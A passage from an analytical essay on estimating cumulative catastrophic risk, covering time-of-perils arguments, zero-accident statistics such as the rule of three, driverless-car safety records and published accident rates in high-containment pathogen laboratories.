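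Developing many technologies at once could also be more or less dangerous than developing them one by one. Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the hazard rate rise with the speed of development to the power ζ. Going twice as fast halves the time needed for a given amount of progress, so it multiplies the cumulative hazard by 2^(ζ − 1), or:

- 0.71 if ζ is one half
- 1, meaning no change, if ζ is 1
- 2 if ζ is 2

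These figures leave out any policy response. In the model, once society has started spending on safety, the threshold value of ζ for a brief acceleration rises from 1 to 1 + β/(γ − 1), because faster development also leads to more safety spending.

This more favourable result relies partly on safety measures that protect against many experiments at once. Monitoring wastewater for signs of a pandemic can do this, because the same system covers any number of laboratories. Trammell and Aschenbrenner say that their assumption doesn't suit measures such as safety equipment that each laboratory must use for its own experiments.

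Most dangerous activities probably carry both state risk and transition risk. In a simple example, suppose the hazard per year is s + cv², where v is the speed of progress, s is the state risk and c sets the size of the transition risk. A fixed amount of progress D takes D/v years, so the cumulative hazard is D(s/v + cv), which is lowest when v = √(s/c). Going slower raises the total because the state risk lasts longer, and going faster raises it because the transition risk grows. If s is above zero, the safest speed is also above zero. In a later version of their paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the risk-minimising growth rate is typically positive and "may easily be high".

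*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) applies the distinction between state risk and step risk to AI. Slower development spreads the same gains in capability over more months, which adds state risk and leaves step risk unchanged. A pause stops step risk while it lasts, but models already in use remain dangerous. Extra time therefore helps only if safety research makes later models less dangerous.

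Gan's scenario concerns an irreversible loss of human control over AI and uses judgments by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. At full speed, the total risk over 18 months of rapid development is 75%, a cumulative hazard of 1.39. If a company instead puts all its computing power into safety research first and then follows the original development path, the total risk is 8%. This figure assumes that safety research is just productive enough for the company to meet the scenario's limits on monthly hazard and delay. Gan points out that nobody has measured this productivity.

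### Is the present a "time of perils"?

The astronomer Carl Sagan wrote of a "time of perils" in which a civilisation has the power to destroy itself but hasn't yet learned to control that power. Ord holds a similar view of the present. In an interview with the Future of Life Institute, he argued that natural risks must be below about 1 in 1,000 per century, because humanity has survived some 2,000 centuries, but that the danger has been much greater since nuclear weapons were invented.

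Thorstad, in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* (2022), defines the time of perils hypothesis as the claim that existential risk will stay high for several centuries and then drop to a low level if humanity survives. He calculates that if the risk instead stayed at 20% per century, humanity would survive four more centuries on average. Cutting the risk in every future century by 90% would add only 45 centuries.

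He then considers an action that cuts the risk in this century alone by a tenth, from 20% to 18%. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries and the later risk is 0.01% per century, the action adds about 160 expected centuries of survival. With the same later risk, it adds three centuries if the dangerous period lasts twenty centuries, and a tenth of a century if it lasts fifty. If the dangerous period lasts two centuries but the later risk is 1% per century, it adds 1.6 centuries. The action therefore has enormous value only if the dangerous period is short and the later risk is very low. Even then, total risk is unbounded in this model, because the later risk never falls to zero.

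Thorstad doubts that such a drop is coming. People who think the present is dangerous usually blame powerful technology, and future technology will probably be more powerful still. He finds that hopes for greater wisdom lack detail. A united humanity would have more reason to prevent catastrophes than separate countries do, but several countries already hold at least 5% of the world's people. Unification would therefore multiply the number of people whose interests such a country considers by at most twenty, far less than the fall in risk that the hypothesis needs. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but most people who expect high existential risk attribute little of it to natural causes.

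He thought an earlier growth model by Aschenbrenner was probably the best argument for the hypothesis, but objected that it treated consumption rather than technology as the source of risk. He added that money can't always buy safety and that safety research can create new dangers. For instance, a system for deflecting asteroids could also steer one towards Earth. Countries may also spend too little on safety, since each would prefer the others to pay.

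Trammell and Aschenbrenner accept that people had mostly asserted the hypothesis without a strong defence, but believe their newer model withstands Thorstad's criticism. The model does treat technology itself as a source of danger, but it still assumes that more spending on safety can lower the risk enough and that governments will choose to spend it. It seems more useful for explaining how a lasting fall in risk could happen than as evidence that one will. Thorstad also set aside the argument that advanced AI could end the dangerous period by managing other risks, so his paper doesn't cover every route to safety.

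Critics reply that they don't need to be confident of a safe future. If there is a 10% chance that the hazard halves every decade, as in the table, and a 90% chance that it never falls, total risk levels off at 91%. Any chance of lasting safety, however small, keeps total risk below 100%, which is also why the total risk for the virus laboratory in the previous section had a limit. But the limit may be very close to 100%, and all the remaining hope depends on that chance. Thorstad answered, in the discussion below his post on moral mathematics, that assigning a probability to a hypothesis still requires an argument.

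The same disagreement affects Thorstad's earlier calculation that even a tiny chance of surviving for a billion years requires a very low risk per century. He assumed a constant risk, but a reader proposed splitting the future into two stages. Suppose humanity has a 1% chance of surviving the next thousand years and, if it does, a 0.01% chance of lasting a billion. Raising the chance of surviving the first thousand years from 1% to 1.01% would then raise the overall chance by one in a hundred million. Thorstad agreed that a constant rate is a poor approximation when risk varies a lot between centuries, but he wanted reasons to expect a strong decline. His calculation seems correct if the risk is constant, and the reader's seems correct if the risk is concentrated near the start.

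### Ord's case for lasting safety

Ord uses "existential security" to mean a state in which existential risk is low and stays low. The forum post *What is existential security* quotes an example from his book *The Precipice*. If the risk is 1% in the first century and falls by a tenth each century, to 0.9%, 0.81% and so on, the chance of never having a catastrophe is 90.46%. The risk never reaches zero, but the risks for all the centuries add up to only 10%. If the risk stayed at 1% per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average.

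Ord gives reasons why constant effort could keep risk falling. Institutions for managing risk and a better understanding of the dangers would protect many later centuries as well as the present one. The number of dangerous technologies to discover may also be limited, so new ones may eventually stop appearing. These are plausible ways for risk to fall, but the risks add up to a finite total only if the fall continues, and an institution that works well for a century may decay in the next.

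### Over a limited time

Laboratories and AI companies don't last forever. Over N years, a floor of f on annual risk adds at most about f × N to the cumulative hazard. In the first table, the floor of 0.01% raises total risk only from 13.9% to 14.1% over a century, but from 13.9% to 68% over ten thousand years. For a laboratory that will operate for fifty years, its average annual risk matters far more than whether the risk would eventually reach zero.

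Even humanity's future may be finite, which would limit the total risk. *What is existential security* considers a constant yearly risk of one in 100 trillion. If some physical limit, such as the death of the last stars, ends that future after a trillion years, the total risk is only about 1%.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner exclude natural catastrophes from their calculation and cite an estimate that the annual rate of such catastrophes is below one in 870,000. If the rate were one in 870,000 and never fell, total risk would be unbounded however well people controlled their own technology. But over a thousand years, natural catastrophes would add only about 0.1% at that rate.

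The same total risk can build up over very different lengths of time. According to *Extinction risk and longtermism*, the Stern Review, a British government report on the economics of climate change, put the chance of extinction at 0.1% a year. At that rate, the chance of surviving one century is about 90%, almost the same as the chance of surviving for all time in Ord's example, because the cumulative hazard is about 0.1 in both cases.

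A short horizon can also reverse the case for faster progress. In the earlier example with two twenty-year stages, doubling the speed of progress roughly halved the total risk over all time. Over the first twenty years alone, it would raise the risk from 2% to 10%, because the more dangerous stage would arrive sooner. Aschenbrenner found that faster growth in a time of perils raises risk at first, even when it improves humanity's long-term chances. People who care mainly about the next few decades could therefore have good reason to prefer slower progress.

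A limit on the hazard rate keeps total risk bounded only if time is also limited. Gan describes an example rule from the AI Futures Project that would cap each AI company's existential risk at 1% per month. A company that stayed at the cap would have a total risk of 26% after 30 months and 95% after 25 years.

An organisation that doesn't know when it will stop could instead set a budget for total risk and use half of what remains each decade. With a budget of 5%, it could allow a risk of 2.5% in the first decade, 1.25% in the second, and so on. The total risk would level off at about 4.9%. But by the tenth decade, the yearly risk would have to be about one in 200,000, and the organisation would need some way to know that it was that low.

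## How much does a record without accidents prove?

An organisation that limits its yearly risk to one in 200,000 needs evidence that it is meeting the limit. The most obvious evidence is accident-free years, but about 600,000 of them would be needed to support a figure that low.

### The rule of three

At a yearly accident risk of p, a laboratory gets through n independent years without an accident with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is large, a long clean record is very unlikely. Statisticians usually reject any value of p that would have given the clean record a chance of less than 5%. The highest value that passes this test solves:

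(1 − p)^n = 0.05

If (1 − p)^n = 0.05, then n × ln(1 − p) = ln(0.05), which is about −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so the upper bound on p is about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended this "rule of three", for n above 30, to surgeons who had not yet seen a particular complication. A surgeon who has done 100 operations without a death can rule out a death rate above about 3% with 95% confidence. A rate of 2% is still quite possible, since it would produce no deaths in 100 operations 13% of the time.

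The 95% describes how often the method works, not the chance that the true rate is below 3/n. That chance also depends on what people knew beforehand.

If the annual accident rate is 3/n, the upper bound after n clean years, the chance of an accident over the next n years is 95%. Fifty clean years therefore can't rule out a 95% risk over the next fifty. To bring the upper bound on total risk down to 5%, the clean record must be ln(0.05)/ln(0.95), or about 58, times as long as the period ahead. A laboratory that plans to operate for another fifty years would need about 2,900 clean laboratory-years, which it could only get by pooling its record with those of similar laboratories.

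Adding these bounds together is also a mistake, because the sum is too high. Suppose none of ten kinds of accident has happened in 1,000 laboratory-years. Each kind has a bound of 0.3% a year, and the ten bounds add up to 3%. But the record contains no accident of any of these kinds, so the bound on all ten together is still 0.3%. *Estimating Risk when Zero Events have been Observed* warns that combining such bounds compounds their pessimism.

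### Laplace's rule and the choice of prior

A Bayesian calculation starts from a prior, a set of probabilities for the possible accident rates before anyone looks at the record. The mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated every rate from zero to 100% as equally likely. Under his rule, the chance of an accident in the next trial is (s + 1)/(n + 2) after s accidents in n trials. If each year counts as one trial, the chance of an accident in the year after 100 accident-free years is 1/102, or about 1%.

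Laplace's figure is about a third of the rule-of-three figure because it is an average, while 3/n is an upper limit. With his prior, the Bayesian 95% upper limit is also close to 3/n. But his prior is strange for a laboratory, because it gives even odds that the yearly accident risk is above 50%. The table shows what other priors imply after the same 100 accident-free years.

| Prior | Average yearly risk after 100 clean years | Total risk over the next 100 years |
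|---|---|---|
| All rates equally likely (Laplace) | 0.98% | 50% |
| Jeffreys prior, a common alternative that gives more weight to extreme rates | 0.50% | 29% |
| Average of 0.1%, with the weight of about 1,000 years of earlier records | 0.09% | 8% |
| Even odds that the rate is exactly zero; otherwise as Laplace | 0.01% | 0.5% |

Every row uses the same record, yet the estimates of yearly risk differ by a factor of about 100. Laplace's prior and the Jeffreys prior give estimates that differ by a factor of two when there have been no accidents, but they would differ by only about 4% if there had been ten.

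*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* argues that people should put what they know into the prior, since supposedly neutral priors can lead to conflicting recommendations. It also warns that cautious upper bounds can backfire when used in later calculations, and concludes that it is "better to be candid than conservative". That advice seems right for choosing between options, but a regulator may not want to rely on a company's candid opinion of its own product.

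### Software that must almost never fail

The problem is most severe for software that controls aircraft and other dangerous machines. Littlewood and Strigini argued in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* (1993) that testing alone can't show that such software fails as rarely as it must. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011), they recalled that their discussions began with requirements for a failure probability below one in a billion per hour, the same figure as in aircraft certification.

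By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of one per billion hours would take three billion hours of failure-free operation, or about 340,000 years. Running a thousand copies at once would still take 340 years. The copies would also have to face realistic and independent conditions, because running the same test a thousand times gives no more information than running it once.

A Bayesian calculation doesn't help much. Someone who knows little about a program beforehand and sees it run for t hours without failing should expect about a 50% chance of a failure in the next t hours, as in the first row of the table. A thousand hours without a failure therefore support a modest forecast about the next thousand hours but provide almost no evidence about the next billion.

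Littlewood and Strigini considered other kinds of evidence. Developers can fix faults as they find them and extrapolate the improvement, but progress slows as the remaining faults become rarer. A good record with earlier products is relevant only if the new one is similar. Programs written by separate teams can still fail on the same inputs, and a mathematical proof that a program meets its specification doesn't show that the specification is right. All of this evidence is useful, but they didn't think it could justify a claim of one failure in a billion hours. A program might still be that reliable without anyone being able to show it.

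### Conservative Bayesian inference

One partial response is to use prior evidence without specifying a complete prior. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) applies this method, called conservative Bayesian inference, to driverless cars. Assessors state only what they can defend, such as 80% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. Then, among all the priors that fit this statement, they find the one that gives the most pessimistic answer.

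Suppose an assessor has confidence θ that the failure rate is no higher than ε, and wants to show that it is no higher than a less demanding target, p. In the worst case, all of the probability θ sits exactly at ε and the rest sits just above p, where the rate misses the target but is as compatible as possible with a clean record. After n trials without a failure, the confidence that the target is met is at least:

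θ(1 − ε)^n ÷ [θ(1 − ε)^n + (1 − θ)(1 − p)^n]

The table gives the number of clean trials needed to reach 95% confidence when ε is a tenth of p. The rule of three requires 3/p clean trials.

| Prior confidence that the rate is at most a tenth of the target | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3.3/p |
| 80% | 1.7/p |
| 90% | 0.8/p |
| 95% | none |

High prior confidence can greatly reduce the testing needed, and *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that this could make testing driverless cars feasible. But at 50% prior confidence, the method requires slightly more testing than the rule of three, and at 95% the assessor already believes more than the tests were meant to show. Failure-free operation also can't raise the guaranteed confidence that the failure rate is no higher than ε, because the true rate might be only slightly above it. To support a claim of one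 failure in a billion hours, an assessor must already have substantial confidence in an even lower rate, so Littlewood and Strigini's problem remains.

The method works better for modest forecasts about software that may have no faults. If the prior probability that it has none is 50%, and it has run n times without failing, the total risk is at most 17% over the next n runs and 2.6% over the next n/10. These limits hold whatever the failure rate would be if the software does have faults, because a high rate would probably have caused a failure already and a low one is unlikely to cause one soon. The rule of three alone would give limits of 95% and 26%.

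*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes "confidence bootstrapping", a way to use such forecasts. A company starts with a small deployment, which limits the early risk, and expands as safe operation supports longer forecasts. However, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) points out that nobody can expect driverless-car software to be free of faults, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. Assessors would have to argue instead that its failure rate is very low.

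Tests may also be correlated. If 1,000 clean tests come in batches of ten and every test in a batch must have the same outcome, they provide only as much evidence as 100 independent tests, and the rule-of-three bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to 3%. The same work on correlated tests found that, after enough tests, a record with some failures can justify more confidence than a record with none. This is probably because an isolated failure among many successes shows that the tests don't all share one outcome.

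### Driverless cars and deaths

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND Corporation report by Kalra and Paddock, calculated how far driverless cars would have to travel to show that they are safe. In 2013, crashes killed 32,719 people in the United States, or 1.09 per 100 million miles driven. To show with 95% confidence that its death rate was no higher, a driverless fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take 12.5 years to cover that distance. If the fleet's death rate were similar to that of human drivers, measuring it to within 20% would require about 8.8 billion miles of driving, with about 96 deaths.

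The benchmark has changed somewhat since then. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts the American traffic death rate at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a fleet would need to drive about 224 million miles without a death.

Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. The total had been about 220 million three months earlier (Waymo, 2026), so it probably passed RAND's figure in July. Waymo drove these miles while running a taxi service, not in the pre-release tests that Kalra and Paddock had thought could never cover enough distance.

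People have died in crashes involving Waymo cars. In San Francisco, a speeding vehicle hit a line of stopped cars that included an empty Waymo, and a passenger in another car died. Shaban reported for NBC Bay Area that this was the first fatal collision in the country involving a car with nobody in the driver's seat. In September 2025, a motorcyclist in Tempe, Arizona, rear-ended an empty Waymo, and another driver then struck and killed the rider, according to Boing Boing (2025). In August 2026, an SUV in Dallas hit a pedestrian and threw him against a Waymo that had slowed to about five miles per hour. Police said nobody was at fault, according to Alvarez (2026) in *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)*.

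Waymo's cars don't appear to have caused any of these deaths. But RAND's benchmark includes every death, so a fair comparison must either count these crashes or remove similar ones from the human figures. At the benchmark rate, 271.3 million miles would produce about three deaths. If the deaths in San Francisco and Tempe were the only two by June, the 95% upper bound on Waymo's rate is about 2.3 per 100 million miles, twice the benchmark. Waymo would need to reach a total of about 578 million miles without another death to bring the upper bound down to the benchmark of 1.09.

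The benchmark is also somewhat too strict for a single fleet. A collision between two cars counts as one crash in the national figures, which include the miles driven by both cars. If one of the cars is a Waymo, the fleet's figures include the same crash but only the Waymo's miles. Waymo notes that the average police-reported crash in the United States involves about 1.8 vehicles.

The evidence on injuries is much stronger. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), a peer-reviewed study by Waymo researchers, covered 56.7 million miles. Waymo has since applied the same methods to all 271.3 million miles and found 82% fewer crashes with any reported injury than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death. The 95% reduction implies about three such crashes, where human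 drivers would have had 58.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety reached a similar result independently. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) found 81% fewer injury crashes over about 50 million driverless miles.

The known deaths don't support the assumption that deaths have also fallen by 95%. A 95% reduction from the national rate would mean about 0.15 expected deaths over Waymo's miles and a 1% chance of two or more, or about 3% after adjusting for crashes between several vehicles. The national rate is only a rough guide to city streets, and Waymo says it doesn't yet have enough miles to draw a statistical conclusion about deaths.

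Simulations offer some indirect evidence. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. Assessors could use results like these to justify a prior. Under conservative Bayesian inference, an assessor already 90% confident that Waymo's death rate was at most a tenth of the human rate would have needed only 76 million miles without a death.

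### When the record no longer fits

A clean record is evidence about the system that produced it. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few for a useful comparison. If the current release had driven 50 million miles without a death, the rule of three would still put the upper limit on its death rate at six per 100 million miles, more than five times RAND's benchmark.

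Older miles can still count if there is good reason to think the changes made the system safer, and researchers have extended conservative Bayesian inference to such cases. But an update may not work as intended. In December 2025, Waymo recalled its software because its taxis had driven past stopped school buses. The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* reports that most of the reported incidents had happened after Waymo finished installing the fix, and that in November 2026 the US road-safety regulator began to examine whether it had worked. Waymo's mileage was also growing quickly, so the number of incidents alone doesn't show that the fix failed.

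A safety record also may not hold when conditions change. Waymo's comparison leaves out freeways, where its cars have driven relatively little, and covers only cities that get little or no snow. Similarly, a laboratory's ten years without an accident while handling one pathogen may be a poor guide to its work with another that spreads more easily.

People may also fail to notice or report accidents. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety estimates that about half of all crashes and a third of injury crashes go unreported. If records include only a fraction d of accidents, a record with none gives an upper bound of 3/(nd) instead of 3/n. If only one laboratory-acquired infection in five is recorded, the bound is five times higher. This affects how to interpret the records of laboratories, discussed later, that show no viral infections. Forecasts based on AI test queries that produced no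 failures have a similar problem.

The way laboratories are selected for study can make even a complete accident record worthless as evidence of low risk. Suppose every serious accident closes a laboratory for good. An investigator who studies only laboratories that are still open will find that none has had a serious accident, however high the risk was. If the investigator instead chose the laboratories when they opened and all of them stayed open, their clean records would be evidence of a low risk.

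### Accidents that nobody could have survived

The most extreme accidents would leave nobody to examine the record. *Anthropic Shadow* (Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2010) argues that people therefore systematically underestimate the frequency of catastrophes that could have wiped them out. The "anthropic shadow" is the paper's term for the histories that nobody could observe.

In one example, a supervolcano has a 50% chance of erupting in each period, and humanity has a 10% chance of surviving each eruption. Each period then has a 50% chance of no eruption and a 5% chance of an eruption that humanity survives. Of the 55% of periods that humanity survives, only one in eleven contains an eruption. Survivors would therefore see eruptions in about 9% of periods, when the true rate is 5.5 times higher.

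*Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow* (Thomas, 2024) replies that someone who has seen few eruptions needs to know which rates best explain everything observed, including humanity's survival. The paper agrees that survivors should expect to see few eruptions if the true rate is 50%, but argues that this answers a different question.

Suppose people have survived 110 periods with ten eruptions, each of which had a 90% chance of being fatal. The chance of surviving that long would have been about three in 10²⁹ if the eruption rate were 50% per period, and about eight in 100,000 if it were one in eleven. Survival is therefore strong evidence for the lower rate. Once the number of eruptions is known, the chance that none was fatal is 0.1¹⁰ whatever the eruption rate, so survival gives no further reason to raise the estimate. The best estimate is the observed frequency, one in eleven.

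Thomas also imagines a Martian who would have existed whatever happened on Earth. She could have discovered that humanity was extinct, while a human could not. But if both know the same history, Thomas sees no reason for them to estimate different eruption rates. This assumes that people should match their beliefs to known chances as usual, even when those chances affect how many observers exist. Some theories of how to reason about one's own existence conflict with that assumption, and Thomas expects it to be controversial. His argument seems convincing for the volcano example, because the 5.5-fold correction treats survival as a reason eruptions look rare, but not as evidence that they are rare.

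The dispute affects estimates of natural extinction risk. In 2019, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall estimated this risk from the fact that humans have existed for about 200,000 years. If the yearly risk μ is constant, the chance of surviving that long is exp(−200,000μ). That chance is less than one in a million if the yearly risk is one in 14,000, and 10% if it is one in 87,000. Using the roughly two million years for which the genus Homo has existed lowers the yearly risk that gives a 10% chance of survival to one in 870,000, the estimate that Trammell and Aschenbrenner cite.

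Snyder-Beattie and colleagues worried that a species may need a long time to develop before it can study its own past. If this always takes 150,000 years, they reasoned, surviving those years may not be evidence about risk, because any species that can study its past must have survived them. Only the last 50,000 years would then count, and the bounds would be four times weaker. If it takes the full 200,000, survival would provide no evidence at all. They tested how well their estimates held up under several such assumptions. Thomas argues that no correction is necessary, because surviving the development period is itself evidence of a low risk. Either way, the bound applies to natural causes, and we can learn little from it about pathogens or AI systems that didn't exist for most of that time.

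### What near misses add

Near misses show how often people come close to an accident. Suppose 1,000 laboratory-years produce 100 near misses, a rate of about 10% a year, and no accidents. By the rule of three, at most about 3% of near misses turn into accidents, so the accident rate is at most 10% × 3%, or 0.3% a year. But the rule gives the same 0.3% bound when applied directly to 1,000 laboratory-years without an accident, so counting the near misses hasn't improved it.

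Near misses improve the estimate when there is separate evidence about how often they lead to harm. If experiments showed that one in 1,000 needle injuries with a particular pathogen causes an infection, 100 such injuries in 1,000 laboratory-years would imply a yearly infection risk from needles of about 0.01% per laboratory. This estimate depends on the accuracy of the experiments, and it leaves out accidents that don't involve a needle injury.

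Near misses can also reveal a fault before it harms anyone. Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions from its taxis' failure to stop for school buses, so a record of crashes alone would have missed the problem. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026), a preliminary report from US accident investigators, describes how a Waymo car struck a nine-year-old near a school in Santa Monica, California, in January 2026. The child survived, so a count of deaths would leave the crash out, but it can still help investigators work out how a fatal crash might happen.

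Near misses are more common than accidents, so a change in their rate can be detected sooner. If a group of laboratories usually has ten near misses a year, it would have twenty by chance in less than 1% of years. An accident rate of one in 1,000 laboratory-years could double without anyone noticing for decades. But the extra near misses might only mean that staff have become more willing to report them, so investigators would still need to look at the individual cases.

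## How often do accidents happen in high-containment laboratories?

Pathogen laboratories have had enough recorded infections for researchers to estimate a rate directly, instead of only setting an upper bound. But the published rates differ by a factor of up to sixty. Part of the gap may reflect real differences in risk, but much of it depends on what researchers count as an accident and how they measure exposure.

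### Biosafety levels

Pathogen laboratories work at one of four biosafety levels (BSLs), and "high containment" means the top two, BSL-3 and BSL-4. Most teaching laboratories use the lower two. A BSL-3 laboratory is separated from other work areas, and staff enter it through double doors. The air pressure inside is lower than outside, so air leaks in rather than out, and fine filters clean the exhaust. BSL-4 laboratories add barriers, such as sealed suits with their own air supply, for agents like the Ebola and Marburg viruses.

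Pathogens have a separate scale of four risk groups. Group 1 doesn't cause disease in healthy adults, while group 4 is likely to cause serious or fatal disease that doctors usually can't prevent or treat. Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues (2026), in *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories*, point out that the biosafety level depends on what staff do with the pathogen as well as on its risk group. A hospital laboratory may grow a group 3 bacterium from a patient's sample before anyone knows what it is. An infection with a group 3 pathogen therefore didn't necessarily happen in a BSL-3 laboratory.

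### From exposure to escape

An exposure is contact with a pathogen, for example through a needle injury or a splash in the eye. Most exposures don't cause an infection, and most infected workers don't infect anyone else. An escape happens when the pathogen gets out of containment, whether in a person, a parcel, the air or the drains. This can happen without an infected worker, as in 2007, when foot-and-mouth disease virus leaked from a damaged wastewater pipe at a British facility and caused an outbreak.

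Two laboratory accidents with the SARS virus differed in how far the infection spread. In 2003, a student in Singapore caught SARS in a laboratory where the virus had contaminated a sample of West Nile virus. Investigators identified 84 contacts and found no further infections. In Beijing in 2004, infected researchers spread the virus outside the laboratory, and the mother of one of them died. The size of even this well-known outbreak is uncertain. Manheim and Lewis (2022), in *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, found one source that put the number of people infected in the community at six and another that put it at eleven.

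### The American select-agent records

The most useful American figures come from the government's select-agent programme, which regulates pathogens and toxins that could severely threaten public health. Laboratories must register before they can hold these agents, and each worker needs approval. The government therefore knows how many laboratories and people are at risk, information that most accident counts lack.

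The programme received 639 reports of releases from 2004 to 2010, according to *Containing the accidental laboratory escape of potential pandemic influenza viruses* (Merler, Ajelli and colleagues, 2013). The term covers spills and needle injuries that never affect anyone outside the room. Eleven of the reports, or one in 58, involved an infection. None of the infected workers died or passed the disease on.

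Lipsitch and Inglesby (2014), in *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, calculated a yearly risk of about 0.2% per laboratory from the four infections that occurred in BSL-3 laboratories over 2,044 laboratory-years. Roughly 10,000 people were approved to work with select agents in any one year, for a total of about 70,000 person-years.

Lipsitch and Inglesby also used the record of the US National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID). Its BSL-3 laboratories had three infections in 634,500 hours of work, which is about 317 person-years at 2,000 hours a year.

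| Events | Exposure | Rate per 10,000 units | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| 639 release reports, select-agent programme | 70,000 person-years | 91 | 84 to 99 |
| 11 infections, select-agent programme | 70,000 person-years | 1.6 | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| 4 infections, BSL-3 select-agent laboratories | 2,044 laboratory-years | 20 | 5 to 50 |
| 3 infections, NIAID BSL-3 laboratories | 317 person-years | 95 | 20 to 276 |

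The ranges allow only for chance and treat the events as independent. They don't allow for missing reports.

NIAID's infection rate per person-year was about sixty times the select-agent programme's, and slightly higher than the programme's rate for all release reports. Chance can't plausibly explain the difference. At the programme's rate, NIAID would have had 0.05 infections on average, and the probability of three or more would have been about one in 50,000.

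The two rates probably differ largely because they measure exposure differently. The programme's person-years include everyone with approval, including people who seldom handle a pathogen, while NIAID's figure covers hours of work. The rates would agree if the average approved person handled pathogens for only 33 hours a year. That seems low for people who had to pass a security check to do that work, so NIAID's work may also have been riskier, or its staff better at recognising infections.

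Over thirty years of full-time work, a worker's risk of at least one infection is about 25% at NIAID's rate and 0.5% at the programme's. A laboratory with ten full-time workers would expect an infection about every 11 years at NIAID's rate, but every 500 years at 0.2% per laboratory-year.

Counting by laboratory is also a problem because one laboratory may be a single room and another a whole building. If a regulator starts counting two laboratories as one, their accident rate per laboratory doubles even though the work is the same.

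The laboratory-years must also come from the same laboratories as the infections. The four infections don't include any from laboratories outside the select-agent programme. The 2,044 laboratory-years over seven years represent an average of 292 laboratories, whereas the United States had 1,362 BSL-3 laboratories in 2008. Dividing the four infections by all American BSL-3 laboratories would therefore be wrong. It would give a yearly risk of 0.04%, about a fifth of the figure for select-agent laboratories.

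Merler and colleagues also cite an estimate that each laboratory has a 0.3% yearly risk of an accidental escape. This is higher than the 0.2% risk of an infection, even though most infections don't lead to an escape. The estimates come from different sources and aren't successive steps in one calculation.

Errors can also be counted per pipetting step, a much smaller unit of exposure than an hour. Garbuglia and colleagues cite experiments with fluorescent tracers that found between 1 and 26 errors per 1,000 steps, depending partly on the worker's experience. At the lowest rate, someone who pipettes 200 times a day makes an error about once a working week. Very few of these errors can lead to an infection, or the rates in the table would be far higher.

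### Worldwide reviews

Researchers who want a worldwide figure mostly have to collect published cases. For *Laboratory-acquired infections and pathogen escapes worldwide between 2000 and 2021* (2023), Blacksell, Dhawan and colleagues searched journals, a biosafety association's database and online reports in English, Chinese and German. They found 309 people with laboratory-acquired infections, eight of whom died, and 16 pathogen escapes. They left out exposures that didn't lead to an infection.

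About 81% of these infections were with risk group 2 pathogens, which are less dangerous than those in groups 3 and 4. Half of all the infections were with *Salmonella* Typhimurium, a common cause of food poisoning, and 109 of those came from a single outbreak linked to teaching and clinical laboratories in 38 American states. Only 42 infections, or about two a year, were clearly with pathogens in groups 3 or 4.

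By contrast, 12 of the 16 escapes involved risk group 3 pathogens. People are probably more likely to publish an account of an escape when the pathogen is dangerous. Blacksell and colleagues also counted an event as an "internal" escape if the pathogen got out of a safety cabinet but stayed in the laboratory, so the total of 16 may overstate how often pathogens left the laboratory. Later readers can easily confuse infections with escapes. Garbuglia and colleagues, for example, describe the 309 cases as a combined total of both, although the original review counted them separately.

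Two years later, *Risk factors and mitigation strategies of laboratory-acquired infections* (Dhawan, Muluneh and colleagues, 2025) reported 712 infections between 2000 and 2024. These included 276 in research laboratories, with eight deaths, and 227 in clinical laboratories, with five deaths. The later review probably included many older cases that the first one had missed or excluded. If both reviews had found every case, the 403 additional infections would all have happened in little more than three years, at almost nine times the earlier yearly rate.

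A single accident can account for most of the infections in a review. In *Tracking the Threat, 50 Years of Laboratory-Acquired Infections*, Zavaleta-Monestel, Rojas-Chinchilla and colleagues (2025) counted about 11,900 infections from 1974 to 2024. Of these, 10,528 came from one leak at a biopharmaceutical factory in Lanzhou, China, in 2019, where expired disinfectant allowed *Brucella* bacteria to get into the air. China therefore has 89% of the infections in their review but only 19 of the more than 430 incidents. Blacksell and colleagues list just 11 infections in China because they counted infections as laboratory-acquired only when they occurred in laboratory staff and students.

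Manheim and Lewis counted incidents instead of infected people, and listed 71 between 1975 and 2016 involving pathogens that someone could use as a weapon or that need similar safeguards. The list mixes accidents with deliberate attacks and weapons tests, and includes missing specimens and exposures that infected nobody. It leaves out most of the *Brucella* infections that account for so many of the cases in the other reviews. Their search wasn't systematic, and they describe the result as "at best a generously underestimated lower bound" on the historical rate in the United States.

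None of these reviews measured how many laboratories or working hours the cases came from, so an accident rate can't be calculated from them. In 1951, Sulkin and Pike did start with a known number of laboratories, surveying about 5,000 in the United States and identifying 1,342 infections, with 39 deaths. Dividing infections by laboratories still wouldn't give a yearly risk, because the infections had built up over many years.

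### How many laboratories are there?

Nobody keeps a complete international register of high-containment laboratories. Merler and colleagues cite a count of 38 BSL-4 laboratories worldwide in 2010 and 2011. Garbuglia and colleagues compare three more recent figures:

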